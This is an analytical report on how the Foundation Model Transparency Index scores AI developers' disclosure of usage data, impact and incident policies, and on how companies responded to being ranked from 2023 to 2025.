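# What the Foundation Model Transparency Index shows about developers' disclosure of usage data

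## What does the index ask about usage, affected people and incidents, and how does it award points?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on how much they make public about their most important models. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) publishes it, and the team includes members from MIT and Princeton, according to the project's home page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025). Editions came out in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that serves as the base for many products and services. The index scores developers, the companies that build these models. A company that offers a model to others inside a product is a deployer, and one firm can be both.

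In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) explain that they started the index because they thought AI was on track to repeat the history of social media, where companies kept quiet about how they moderated content and shared user data, and serious harm followed. They borrowed the method from the social sciences, where an index such as the UN's Human Development Index combines many small measurements into one number. Their index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions about public disclosure, called indicators, each worth one point.

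The indicators fall into three domains. "Upstream" covers the data, labor and computing power that go into a model, "model" covers its properties, capabilities and risks, and "downstream" covers its distribution, use, policies and effects after release. Each domain has subdomains, such as Impact, and a company's score in a subdomain is the percentage of the available points it earns. All indicators have equal weight, so in the 2025 edition a developer gets as much credit for posting its terms of use as for revealing how many queries its model answers in a month.

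The index awards points for disclosure, not good conduct. Under the 2023 rules, a company that disclosed that it had no way to compensate or otherwise help harmed users earned the same point as a company that described one.

### From flagship model to published score

The index scores each company on one model, its flagship. In 2025, participating companies chose theirs in consultation with the index team, based on the resources spent on the model, its capabilities and its effect on society (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*). OpenAI's was o3 and IBM's was Granite 3.3. For the downstream indicators in 2023, Bommasani and colleagues also chose one distribution channel per company. OpenAI's was its API, the interface programmers use to send queries to a model, rather than ChatGPT.

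The team's method of gathering information has changed with every edition. In 2023 the team used only public material. For each indicator, researchers used Google to search the developer's website for the model's name and a set keyword, and read the first ten results. They also went through a list of central documents for each model. They stopped searching once they found one piece of evidence that fully justified a point.

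In 2024 the team asked companies to write their own transparency reports, with an answer for each of the 100 indicators, and 14 did. A company could now earn a point for information that it first published in its report. The 2024 reports label such cases. For example, the entry on data size in Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024) has a field headed "New disclosure?".

The 2025 edition combined the two methods. The team contacted 23 companies, and seven sent reports (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer). Researchers wrote reports for another six (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) from public sources. An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 also searched those sources, and a person checked its findings. Wan and colleagues report that the agent was most useful for downstream indicators, where it found additional information on 3 to 14 indicators per company.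 Disclosures about usage tend to be scattered across help pages and blog posts, and people miss them. The 2023 search did not use an agent, so a few of its zeros may reflect pages that nobody found, although the companies had the chance to point them out.

Two team members then score every indicator independently. In 2025, the scorers agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 pairs of company and indicator, up from about 85% in the earlier editions. When they disagree, they discuss the indicator and agree on a score with a written justification. Every company, including those that sent no report, receives its draft scores and can contest them or add information. After the company checks the report a final time, the team publishes it with the disclosure, score and justification side by side.

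### The 2023 and 2024 indicators

The team used the same 100 indicators in the first two editions. Seven made up the Impact subdomain. Three more, from the subdomains on user data protection and feedback, also relate to usage and its consequences. The quoted words in the table come from the definitions that Bommasani and colleagues published.

| Indicator | What the developer had to disclose | What was enough for the point |
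|---|---|---|
| Monitoring mechanism | For each distribution channel, "a monitoring mechanism for tracking model use" | A reasonable attempt to describe it, or a statement that the channel has no monitoring |
| Downstream applications | "the number of applications dependent on the foundation model" | A meaningful estimate, with some account of what "dependent" means |
| Affected market sectors | "the fraction of applications corresponding to each market sector" | A meaningful summary, even a vague or incomplete one |
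| Affected individuals | "the number of individuals affected by the foundation model" | A meaningful estimate, with a clear account of what "affected" means |
| Usage reports | "usage statistics describing the impact of the model on users" | A meaningful summary, even a vague or incomplete one |
| Geographic statistics | "statistics of model usage across geographies" | Meaningful country-level figures, even vague or incomplete ones |
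| Redress mechanism | "any mechanism to provide redress to users for harm" | The mechanism, or a statement that none exists |
| Usage data access protocol | "a protocol for granting external entities access to usage data" | A clear description, or a statement that the developer shares no usage data with outsiders |
| Feedback summary | "a report or summary" of the feedback received, or of the developer's response to it | A meaningful summary, even a vague or incomplete one |
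| Government inquiries | "a summary of government inquiries related to the model" | A meaningful summary, even a vague one, or a summary of inquiries about user data alone |

Earning a point requires little disclosure. Under the wording for market sectors, for example, a developer could probably have earned the point with a paragraph naming its customers' main industries and their rough shares. Developers still earned very few of the Impact points.

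The indicator's notes also define "affected individuals" narrowly, as mainly the potential users of applications. Job applicants whose résumés a model has screened, but who have never opened the product, would mostly not be counted.

The list had no indicator for disclosing that a model was involved in a security breach or in misuse, so a developer could have kept a serious breach secret in 2023 without losing points. The closest match was in the notes on usage reports, which gave the major categories of harm caused by the model as one example of a usage statistic. Developers could also earn a point for having a channel through which outsiders could report problems.

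### The 2025 redesign

For the third edition, the team rewrote most of the list. Wan and colleagues count only 9 of the 100 indicators as unchanged. Another 36 are old ones that the team modified, merged or split, and 55 are new. The team made many indicators stricter because it thought it had been giving points for useless statements, such as that a language model is capable of "text generation". But companies had disclosed nothing at all on some topics, so after talking to them, the team narrowed several questions to the five largest items, such as the top five distribution channels.

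Three downstream subdomains now cover this report's topic and account for 19 of the 100 points. Usage Data has five indicators and Impact has seven. Here "usage data" means information on how much people use a model, where they use it and for what. Separate upstream indicators cover user conversations that a developer uses as training data. Each company's report reprints the criteria next to the scores, and the summary below follows Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*.

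| Subdomain | Indicator | What earns the point |
|---|---|---|
| Usage Data | Distribution channels with usage data | The top five channels from which the developer receives usage data |
| | Amount of usage | Queries per month on each of the top five channels, to one significant figure |
| | Classification of usage data | An anonymized, representative dataset that sorts queries into categories; access may be for researchers only |
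| | Data retention and deletion policy | How long the developer keeps data, how deletion works and how soon it reaches the model |
| | Geographic statistics | Meaningful country-level figures, even vague or incomplete ones |
| Impact | Internal products and services | The developer's own top five products that use the model |
| | External products and services | The top five products by other companies, or a statement that the developer has no such metrics |
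| | Users of internal products and services | Monthly active users of each of the top five internal products, to one significant figure |
| | Consumer/enterprise usage | The percentage split, by queries or revenue |
| | Enterprise users | The top five enterprise customers, by queries or revenue, or a statement that the developer has no access to enterprise usage data |
| | Government use | The five largest government contracts, minus any whose existence is confidential by agreement |
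| | Benefits assessment | Any quantitative assessment of actual or potential benefits |

Only geographic statistics, of the ten older indicators, kept both its question and its threshold, so it is the only one that readers can compare across all three editions without accounting for a change of wording. Monthly users of the developer's top products replaced the number of affected individuals. The new figure is far easier to verify, but it leaves out everyone who encounters the model through another company's product. The indicators on redress, government inquiries and outside access to usage data have no direct successor.

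Post-deployment Monitoring, the third subdomain, has seven indicators. Three concern outsiders who look for flaws:

- a bug bounty, meaning payment or recognition for reported vulnerabilities
- a responsible disclosure policy, which tells outsiders how to report a flaw and what happens next
- a safe harbor, meaning a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith

A developer can earn any of these points, or the one for coordinating evaluations with government bodies after release, by stating plainly that it has no such program or policy. The feedback point is now harder to earn because the developer has to disclose both a way to submit feedback and a summary of what users reported. The old list gave a point for each.

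The last two indicators cover whether the developer discloses "major security incidents involving the model" and "misuse incidents involving the model". A security incident is an attack from outside, such as a data breach. A misuse incident is the use of the model to do real-world harm, for instance in a disinformation campaign. The team awards each point for having a stated policy, and does not require the developer to make every incident public. The policy must state how to submit a report, how quickly the developer will respond, and when and whether it will disclose the results.

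A point for misuse reporting is evidence that a developer has a procedure, but weak evidence that the public will hear of any misuse. Anthropic had published a report on malicious uses of its Claude models, but Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* records that it got no point because the scorers found no policy on communicating misuse reports to the public. IBM got the point, although its answer describes no actual incident. That answer, in Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, sets out a written procedure: reports go to the company's security response team, the model's developers try to respond within 48 hours, and disclosure may follow if the person in charge recommends it.

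The security indicator is no firmer. Anthropic earned that point while telling the team that it made no commitment to disclose its security issues.

### When the developer does not have the information

Developers often cannot see how people use their models. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on a private machine, and a cloud company that resells access may not share its usage figures. Earlier editions made no general allowance for this. According to Wan and colleagues, since 2025 a developer can earn the point on several indicators by disclosing that it lacks the information and naming the party it relies on to provide it. The team also generally awards the point when a contract forbids disclosure, provided the developer is clear about that obligation.

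IBM earned three of the five Usage Data points by stating that it had no data to report. On the amount of usage, IBM answered that it has no access to external usage data for any channel that distributes its Granite models. It added that its terms and conditions bar it from seeing such data even on watsonx.ai, a platform that IBM owns and runs. Stanford CRFM awarded the point, explaining that "Disclosure about no usage data suffices". IBM gave the same answer on distribution channels and on the classification of queries, and earned those points as well.

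When asked about enterprise users, IBM again said that it had no access to usage data, but this time it received no points. The scorers reasoned that IBM could have ranked its customers by the revenue they bring in. That seems right, because a company knows how much its customers pay even though it may not know what they do with a model.

The scorers were more lenient than the rule the paper describes. IBM pointed to its own terms and conditions and named no other party that holds the figures. In its answer on geographic statistics, which earned no point, IBM also said that most watsonx.ai usage was in the United States, which is hard to reconcile with having no access to the platform's usage data.

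Anthropic replied that it could not disclose how many people use its main products each month, and Stanford CRFM scored the answer zero.

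## How much have developers disclosed on these indicators since 2023?

In 2023, developers disclosed very little about how people used their models. Bommasani and colleagues scored ten companies on the seven Impact indicators. The companies earned 8 of the 70 possible points, or 11%, the lowest share in any subdomain. Five of those points were for describing how the company monitors use of its model, and three were for saying how many applications depended on it. No company earned a point for affected market sectors, affected individuals, usage reports, geographic statistics or redress. By comparison, the average score on the whole index was 37 out of 100.

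Outsiders also learn little from the five monitoring points, because a company can explain how it tracks use without revealing what it found.

Seven months later, in the 2024 edition, the average score on the whole index had risen 21 points to 58. Wan and colleagues attribute much of the rise to information that companies published for the first time in their reports, covering an average of 16.6 indicators per company. Most of this new information was about the human labor behind training data, the computing power used in training, and usage policies. A usage policy sets out what people may do with a model, but outsiders can't learn from it how people actually use the model. The rise is therefore weak evidence that developers had become more open about usage.

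### The 2025 scores

In 2025 the overall average fell back to 41. The percentages below are those Wan and colleagues report for the three subdomains on usage, impact and monitoring, with the number of points each represents.

| Company | Usage Data (5 points) | Impact (7 points) | Post-deployment Monitoring (7 points) | Total (19 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 80% (4) | 86% (6) | 100% (7) | 17 |
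| Writer | 100% (5) | 86% (6) | 86% (6) | 17 |
| AI21 Labs | 20% (1) | 71% (5) | 71% (5) | 11 |
| Anthropic | 60% (3) | 29% (2) | 57% (4) | 9 |
| OpenAI | 20% (1) | 14% (1) | 71% (5) | 7 |
| Amazon | 20% (1) | 0% | 57% (4) | 5 |
| Google | 0% | 29% (2) | 43% (3) | 5 |
| Mistral | 0% | 14% (1) | 43% (3) | 4 |
| Meta | 0% | 14% (1) | 29% (2) | 3 |
| Midjourney | 20% (1) | 29% (2) | 0% | 3 |
| Alibaba | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
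| DeepSeek | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| **Average** | **25%** | **29%** | **43%** | **6.2** |

(The running text of the 2025 paper gives IBM 80% and 100% on Impact and Usage Data. The scores in IBM's own published report add up to 86% and 80%, as in the table.)

IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, earned 9 of the 16 points awarded for Usage Data. The other eleven companies earned 7 of a possible 55 points (13%), and Anthropic earned 3 of those 7. Points for Impact were only slightly less concentrated, with IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs earning 17 of the 26 awarded.

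Monitoring scores are higher, probably because most of those indicators cover policies, and a company can earn several of the points by stating that it has no policy. In the rest of the downstream domain, companies also disclose their rules far more readily than what happens under them. They averaged 69% on their acceptable use policies and 75% on measures against misuse by users and attackers.

Part of the spread in scores comes from who prepared each report. The seven companies that prepared their own earned 49% of the points in these three subdomains, and the six whose reports the index team prepared earned 14%. Companies that decline to take part may be less open, but they may also miss credit for data they don't have, because the index gives that credit only if somebody says the data is lacking. Alibaba and DeepSeek release their models' weights, as IBM does, and cannot count the queries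 that people run on their own machines. If either company had said so, it might have earned some of the points that IBM did.

Wan and colleagues add that they searched mostly in English and may have missed material from companies outside the United States, although a Chinese speaker did an extra round of searches for Alibaba and DeepSeek.

### How Writer scored 100% without a usage figure

Writer has a perfect score on Usage Data even though, as Wan and colleagues write, no company provides detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. The table gives four companies' answers on six of the indicators, with the score in brackets.

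| | IBM | Writer | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of usage | No access to the data (1) | "No disclosure to company" (1) | Nothing found (0) | Not disclosed (0) |
| Categories of use | No access to the data (1) | "No disclosure to company" (1) | Public dataset (1) | Not disclosed (0) |
| Geography | Most watsonx.ai usage is in the US (0) | "No disclosure to company" (1) | Figures for the top 30 countries (1) | Not disclosed (0) |
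| Monthly users | No access to the data (1) | About 40,000 (1) | Declined to say (0) | Not disclosed (0) |
| Security incident policy | Yes (1) | Too vague (0) | Yes (1) | Yes (1) |
| Misuse incident policy | Yes (1) | Yes (1) | None found (0) | Not disclosed (0) |

According to Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*, Writer earned four of its five Usage Data points with answers that contain no information. Its entry for the distribution channels from which it receives usage data is "Not disclosed", and its entries for the amount, categories and geography of use are "No disclosure to company". The scorers gave a point for each of these answers, with the comment "Company acknowledges no disclosure". Writer earned the fifth point by stating that its model retains no user data.

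"No disclosure to company" probably means that the businesses running Writer's model do not share their figures with Writer. Wan and colleagues seem to read it that way, since they say that IBM and Writer lack key information from deployers. The rule on missing information could then justify the points, although under that rule the developer should also name whoever holds the data, and Writer named nobody.

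It is hard to believe that Writer has no usage data. It offers the model through only two channels, one of which is its own API. In the same report, it says that its platform has about 40,000 monthly active users, that roughly 75% of usage is by enterprises, and that it can see "broad use case data and usage analytics". Since Writer can count its monthly users, it can presumably estimate their queries to one significant figure, which is all the indicator requires.

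The scorers did not treat such answers consistently. In Writer's report, they used the same comment about acknowledging no disclosure to justify zeros on two other indicators, which cover the model's standing instructions and how often Writer enforces its usage policy. OpenAI's entry on distribution channels reads "Not disclosed", like Writer's, but Stanford CRFM gave it zero with the comment "No response". Most likely OpenAI left the field blank and Writer filled it in. If so, much of the gap between Writer's 100% and OpenAI's 20% is due to whether a company wrote that it was disclosing nothing.

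IBM's score has the same weakness. It earned three points for having no data to report and only one other, for its policy on keeping and deleting data. Seven of the nine points that IBM and Writer earned here therefore reflect an absence of information. Without those seven, the thirteen companies have 9 points out of 65, or 14%. That would put Usage Data below Data Properties, which has the lowest average in the 2025 edition at 15%. The 14% figure is a better measure of what the public can learn about usage than 25%, but it may still be too generous, because other companies could have earned points the same way.

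Writer and IBM disclosed more to earn their Impact scores. Writer gave the user number and the enterprise share, and reported that a research agent built on its model cut the time needed to compare five software products by about 90%. It received the point for its five largest customers although it identified them only by type, such as "a global beauty brand". IBM listed seven of its products that use Granite and said that the U.S. Open tennis tournament had produced 220% more match reports with the model's help. But Stanford CRFM also gave IBM two Impact points for having no access to figures on outside products and monthly users, and a third for explaining that it could not name government customers without their consent.

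### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disclosed

Anthropic published the most useful evidence. It earned its points on categories and geography with the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of studies of how people use Claude. Stanford CRFM credited it with a dataset that sorts queries by type, and with figures for the 30 countries with the largest shares of usage and the 20 with the most usage per person. Readers can find what fraction of Claude's use comes from a given country, but not how many queries that is, because Anthropic does not publish total usage.

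Anthropic did not earn the point for data retention because the scorers could not tell how quickly a deletion reaches the model. OpenAI earned that point, its only one in Usage Data, by explaining that it generally deletes conversations within 30 days of a user's request.

OpenAI's report gives no information on the amount of usage, its categories, its geography, the number of users, the split between consumers and enterprises, the largest customers or government contracts. OpenAI earned its only Impact point by naming ChatGPT's paid plans and the Deep Research tool as the products that run on o3. It also sought the point on benefits, citing test scores and the claim that o3 makes 20% fewer major errors than its predecessor on difficult real-world tasks. Stanford CRFM denied the point, saying that an assessment should cover "real-world tasks, not benchmarks". This requirement looks stricter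 than the published criterion, which accepts any quantitative assessment of actual or potential benefits.

Google wrote its own report and still scored zero on Usage Data. It acknowledged that it does not publish the information for 30 of the 100 indicators, and it sometimes gave a reason. Wan and colleagues report that, for distribution channels and downstream impact, Google said some aspects are complex to measure. That is a fair reason for not saying which products matter most, but a poor one for withholding a count of queries, since an answer such as "50 million a month" would be enough.

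OpenAI, Google and Meta all run large consumer products, so they can see far more usage than IBM says it can, but together they earned 1 of 15 Usage Data points and 4 of 21 Impact points. Some of their scores were among the lowest on these indicators. The highest scores went to companies that said they had little to report.

### Incidents and feedback

IBM earned the points for both incident indicators, one on security and one on misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic earned only the security point, and Writer earned only the misuse point.

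OpenAI told the index team that outsiders can file encrypted reports of security incidents, that staff are on call around the clock, and that it publishes an analysis of the cause within five business days of recovery. OpenAI gave no answer on misuse. Writer's users can click a button to flag an output as inaccurate or inappropriate, and a team reviews flagged outputs within 30 days. Stanford CRFM awarded Writer the misuse point for this, although Writer said in the same answer that it does not publish an incident report. Presumably, answering "no" satisfies the requirement to state whether the company discloses results. On security, Writer referred to its legal and regulatory obligations in general terms, which the scorers did not count as a policy.

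None of these answers from IBM, OpenAI or Writer includes a count of incidents, so the reports don't show how often people misused the three models in 2025 or how often attacks succeeded.

The scoring of user feedback was inconsistent. IBM described its feedback channels and gave the required summary, reporting that users mostly raise problems with configuration files and chat templates and ask for features such as more languages. OpenAI and Writer each listed their channels but gave no summary, and OpenAI got zero for that reason while Writer got the point.

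One point is worth 14 percentage points in this subdomain, so small differences between companies mean little. The scorers agreed at a high rate, but this shows only that two people usually gave the same company the same score, not that they held every company to the same standard. Wan and colleagues say they changed a small number of scores late in the process to make the criteria consistent, but they evidently missed this one.

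### Has disclosure increased?

The rise in the Impact score from 11% in 2023 to 29% in 2025 does not mean that transparency nearly tripled, mainly because the questions are different. The Impact subdomain has seven indicators in each edition, but none of them is the same. Wan and colleagues describe only one of the 2025 Impact indicators as retained, the one on the developer's own products and services, and it belonged to another subdomain in 2023.

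The companies also changed, and only six appear in both editions: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Those six earned 11 of 42 Impact points in 2025, and AI21 Labs earned five of the 11. IBM and Writer, which raised the 2025 average considerably, were not in the 2023 edition. Apart from those two and AI21 Labs, the other ten companies earned 9 of 70 points, or 13%. The questions still differ between editions, but most companies' scores show no surge in disclosure.

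Some of the improvement by individual companies may also reflect the more generous rule on missing information. Between 2024 and 2025, IBM's downstream score rose by 13 points and Writer's by 11. In 2025, IBM earned six points on Usage Data and Impact by explaining that it lacked information or could not share it, and Writer earned at least four by acknowledging that it had disclosed nothing.

The indicator on developers' own products doesn't help much in tracking change because its criterion changed. In 2023, developers had to disclose whether any of their products used the model, and in 2025 they had to disclose the top five. The indicator is also a poor measure of openness about usage, because companies advertise their products anyway.

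Geographic statistics allow a more direct comparison because the wording stayed the same. None of the ten companies scored on them in 2023. The disclosures are a safer guide than the scores, since in 2025 Writer earned a point for answering "No disclosure to company", while IBM got zero even though it at least named its main market. Anthropic had no point for country figures in 2023, but by 2025 it was publishing them for dozens of countries.

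Companies' own documents can also show a decline in disclosure. In 2024, OpenAI described how its reviewers and automated systems detect misuse, and how it warns, suspends or bans repeat offenders. Wan and colleagues found much less about this in the document OpenAI published with o3. In the passage they quote, OpenAI says only that the model can refuse to use its image generator when a request may break the rules.

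## How did developers respond to being ranked?

In 2023, each of the ten companies had two weeks to contest its scores but could do little else to change them. The next edition let companies raise their scores by publishing more. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), 14 of the 19 companies approached submitted reports. Eight of the ten companies from 2023 took part again, while Cohere and Inflection declined.

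The reports contained 233 pieces of previously unpublished information, which added 14.2 points to the average score. Some companies disclosed far more than others. AI21 Labs released its first model card, a document describing a model's properties and limits, and scored 50 points more than in 2023. OpenAI gained one point. Its only new information was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate.

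Some of the new information was easy to provide. Three companies improved their scores on data labor by stating that they used no outside workers to produce training data. Writer gave more detail, disclosing that it had trained its model on 1,024 chips for 74 days and how much energy this took.

Hardly any of the gains concerned usage. Of the eight companies in both editions, AI21 Labs, Anthropic and Google each gained one Impact point and the other five gained none. By comparison, AI21 Labs gained six points on computing. Companies still earned no points on four of the seven Impact indicators, including usage reports and geographic statistics.

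### Half as many reports in 2025

Bommasani and colleagues report on the index's website that participation fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, when seven of 23 companies filed reports. Part of the fall came from a change in the list of companies. The team approached at least eight for the first time, including Apple, Nvidia and DeepSeek, and none of them filed. But only seven of the 14 companies that filed in 2024 did so again. Not all of the other seven refused, because the team dropped developers that had released no model in 2025.

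According to Wan and colleagues, Microsoft, which took part in 2024, declined to do so again. 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere and Nvidia also declined. Stability AI, which had also taken part before, and Zhipu AI did not reply. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer. Another thought this kind of transparency inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses. That is hard to accept, because the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, also sell to businesses.

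A third company said that its team was too busy. This is plausible because companies had four weeks, or up to six on request, to answer 100 questions, and large developers had told the index team in 2024 that lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives all had to agree before the company could release anything.

Anthropic and DeepSeek declined to file, but they responded to the draft scores that the team sent them. Wan and colleagues describe Anthropic's engagement as extensive.

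Companies could raise their draft scores by responding to them. On average, they clarified, corrected or added to their answers on 18.9 indicators, and their final scores were 9.7 points higher than the drafts. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. The final average was 41, so nearly a quarter of it came from this stage. The gain may reflect corrected scoring as well as new disclosure, because companies could also earn points by pointing out information the scorers had missed or misread.

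### What companies said when they withheld information

In 2025, companies often acknowledged withholding information where they had previously written nothing. Amazon did so for 33 indicators. Anthropic gave the same reply for 27, that the information was "proprietary and not disclosed publicly to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". This is very unlikely to be the full reason in all 27 cases.

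Google gave different reasons for not disclosing different kinds of information. It argued that details of its training data could help someone poison the data by planting harmful material in it. It described its development costs as highly confidential, and said that the industry had no standard method for reporting environmental effects. It also argued that competitors could combine figures for computing power with a model's size and architecture to work out how Google builds its models.

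The argument about computing power is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to usage data, because a monthly count of queries wouldn't reveal how a company trained its model. Competitors could learn something about market share from the count, which I suspect is the real objection, although Wan and colleagues do not list it among Google's reasons. For downstream impact, the only reason they report is that it is difficult to measure.

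Other developers had told the team in 2024 that they did not have the information and that producing it would be expensive. That problem is different from secrecy, and a ranking is unlikely to solve it unless a developer cares enough about its score to pay for the work.

### IBM and Writer rose while others fell

Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, and seven of them lost points. The table shows the two that gained and the three that lost the most.

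| Company | 2024 score | 2025 score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |

The stricter questions in 2025 probably account for some of the losses. They also make the gains at IBM and Writer more impressive, though both companies benefited from the new rule on missing information. IBM took the exercise seriously, writing almost every answer in the format of the index team's sample answers, and it earned six points that no other company earned.

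Stanford partners with IBM and Google through the two bodies that house the index. Wan and colleagues disclose these partnerships and say they did not affect the scores. Google scored zero on Usage Data, which shows no sign of favoritism.

Mistral's fall is the hardest to interpret because its flagship was a model anyone could download in 2024 and a closed one in 2025. Mistral also stopped writing its own report for the index. Meta filed a report and released its model's weights in both years, so its fall is better evidence of a company becoming more secretive. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the index team, notes that Meta published no technical report for its flagship Llama 4. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power, which it had identified as Microsoft in 2024.

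Among the six companies scored in all three editions, the lowest scorers tended to rise and the highest to fall. Amazon went from 12 to 39 and AI21 Labs from 25 to 66, while Meta fell from 54 to 31 and OpenAI from 48 to 35. Wan and colleagues suggest that the biggest developers want to avoid a particularly low rank but have little reason to seek a high one. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, scored between 31 and 46 in 2025. The explanation is plausible, but six companies are too few to test it, and extreme scores tend to move towards the middle even without such incentives.

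### What companies published outside the index

The fullest public evidence on usage comes from studies that companies published on their own initiative. Anthropic's 2024 Clio study sorted one million consumer conversations with Claude into anonymized categories. It showed what people used Claude for, but left out business customers. By itself, the study would probably not earn the 2025 index's point for classifying queries, which requires a dataset, not only a summary of findings.

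Anthropic did earn that point with its later Economic Index. In September 2025, the *Anthropic Economic Index report* added an analysis of where Claude's users are, which matches the indicator on geographic statistics, and another of how firms use Claude through the API. For the January 2026 edition, which covers conversations from November 2025, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer set questions about anonymized transcripts, such as how complex the task was, how much autonomy the user gave Claude, whether Claude succeeded, and whether the task was for work, education or personal use.

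Anthropic could also use the success measure to claim the point for assessing benefits, which the scorers had denied to OpenAI because it relied on benchmarks. But Claude is grading its own work, so the success rates are somewhat suspect. The transcripts come from Claude.ai and Anthropic's own API, so they exclude people who use Claude through another company's cloud service.

In 2025, OpenAI published a study of ChatGPT use that covered consumer accounts but not business ones. ChatGPT runs on several models, so totals for the product would not show how much people used o3, the model the index scored OpenAI on. A breakdown of what people ask ChatGPT is closest to the indicator on classifying queries, but earning that point requires a dataset that researchers can use.

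The index can also miss useful disclosures that its indicators don't cover. Wan and colleagues note that OpenAI discloses significantly more than Anthropic about its models' effects on users' mental health after release. None of the 19 indicators on usage, impact and monitoring covers this, although it is surely among the things the public most wants to know.

Reports on misuse have a different gap. Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 describes operations that the company disrupted. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, mention a domestic surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali, and work on guidance software for weapons in Yemen. Such cases are far more informative than a policy, but they include only misuse that Anthropic detected and decided to publish, so nobody can use them to estimate how common misuse is.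 Like Anthropic's earlier report on misuse, this one would not earn the index's point for misuse incidents. Allison-Hope and Wallace want AI companies to report on a fixed schedule and use the same categories every year, which would at least let readers follow a trend.

The best evidence on practice since the 2025 edition comes from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, where Wallace works. For its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. They assessed 13 organizations and divided four broad practices into 19 activities (Smith, 2026, *Report on foundation model impacts released*). Nine of the 13 are also in the 2025 index. Three of the other four, Cohere, Microsoft and Stability AI, had declined to file for the index or had not replied.

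Partnership on AI separates the leaders in each practice from the rest of the field:

| Practice | Leaders' progress | Progress by the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing usage information | Significant | Limited or moderate (the summary gives both) |
| Enabling and sharing research on social effects | Moderate | Moderate |
| Reporting incidents and policy violations | Moderate | Limited |
| Sharing user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

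These ratings describe progress since 2025, not the amount disclosed, so they cannot be converted into index scores. But they suggest that the gap between a few companies and the rest persisted into 2026. Partnership on AI also concludes that companies hosting their own models can track how and why people use them without compromising privacy, which weakens one possible excuse for not disclosing usage data.

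Partnership on AI asked in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* (Tanjaya and Pratt, 2025) what people use these systems for, how the systems help them, and which harms are most common or severe. A year later, it found that the public knew more than ever about usage and possible effects on jobs, but still did not know how common harms and serious incidents were. For instance, developers report child sexual abuse material, but the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown.

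### Did the ranking cause the disclosures?

The index clearly prompted some disclosure. Companies published facts for the first time in reports they wrote for it, and some set up internal procedures to produce those reports. Wan and colleagues say that the 2025 index also led some companies to make new disclosures about how they protect their model weights from theft. An earlier study had found that 11 of 16 companies that promised the White House they would protect their weights had published nothing about how they did so by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies earned the point for describing their protections.

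It is much harder to find a usage disclosure that the index prompted. Writer's figure of about 40,000 monthly users may be one, if Writer had not already published it. Anthropic's classification of queries is not, because Anthropic disclosed it before the indicator existed and so got credit for something it was already doing. Wan and colleagues cite Anthropic's Clio and Economic Index among the existing work that motivated their new questions on usage.

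Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2024 that companies rarely reveal why they change their practices and usually have several reasons, and concluded only that the index "likely contributes" to improvement. As evidence that rankings can work, they cited Kogen's 2022 study of Ranking Digital Rights, whose index scored 26 technology companies on free expression and privacy. Kogen read the organization's internal documents, interviewed people from 11 of the companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the ranking had a clear influence. Bommasani and colleagues had no comparable evidence for their own index.

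Bommasani and colleagues did make one useful comparison, between the eight companies they had ranked in 2023 and six newcomers. They modeled it on face recognition research in which three systems that had done badly in a published audit for demographic bias improved within a year, while two systems outside the original audit still had large disparities. The six newcomers scored only one point lower on average than the companies ranked before.

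This counts against the idea that being ranked made companies more open, though not decisively, since the newcomers could read the 2023 results too. The team sent both groups a list of 100 questions and published their answers. The request itself may have prompted more disclosure than embarrassment over a low score did. If so, the fall from 14 reports to seven is a serious problem, because the index can prompt new disclosures only from companies that cooperate.

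Demand from business customers is probably the strongest rival explanation. Some developers told the team in 2024 that they took part because customers had asked about the transparency of their products. In 2025, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, against 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Amazon is an exception, with 39. Customers can also get what they need in private, and some developers said they tell their customers much more than they tell the public. A business choosing a model wants to know what data went into it and how it behaves, and has little use for a count of other people's queries.

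Commercial interest also explains a good deal of what developers disclose. In 2025, 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, which help sell the models, but only four published risk evaluations at release. Anthropic's usage studies may fit the same pattern. Evidence that people do valuable work with Claude is good advertising, whereas publishing its total number of queries would invite comparison with ChatGPT.

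Lawsuits discourage some disclosures and encourage others. Wan and colleagues think that copyright cases discourage companies from describing their training data, and that publishing risks could expose companies to claims from people their models have harmed. Publishing a count of misuse incidents would presumably create the same risk. Published terms of use can help a company defend itself in court, which may partly explain why companies publish their rules much more readily than what happens under them.

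Stanford HAI plays down such pressures and attributes the differences mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritize transparency. Scores within the industry range from 14 to 95, so companies evidently have a choice. But the large gap between business-focused companies and the rest suggests their customers influence that choice.

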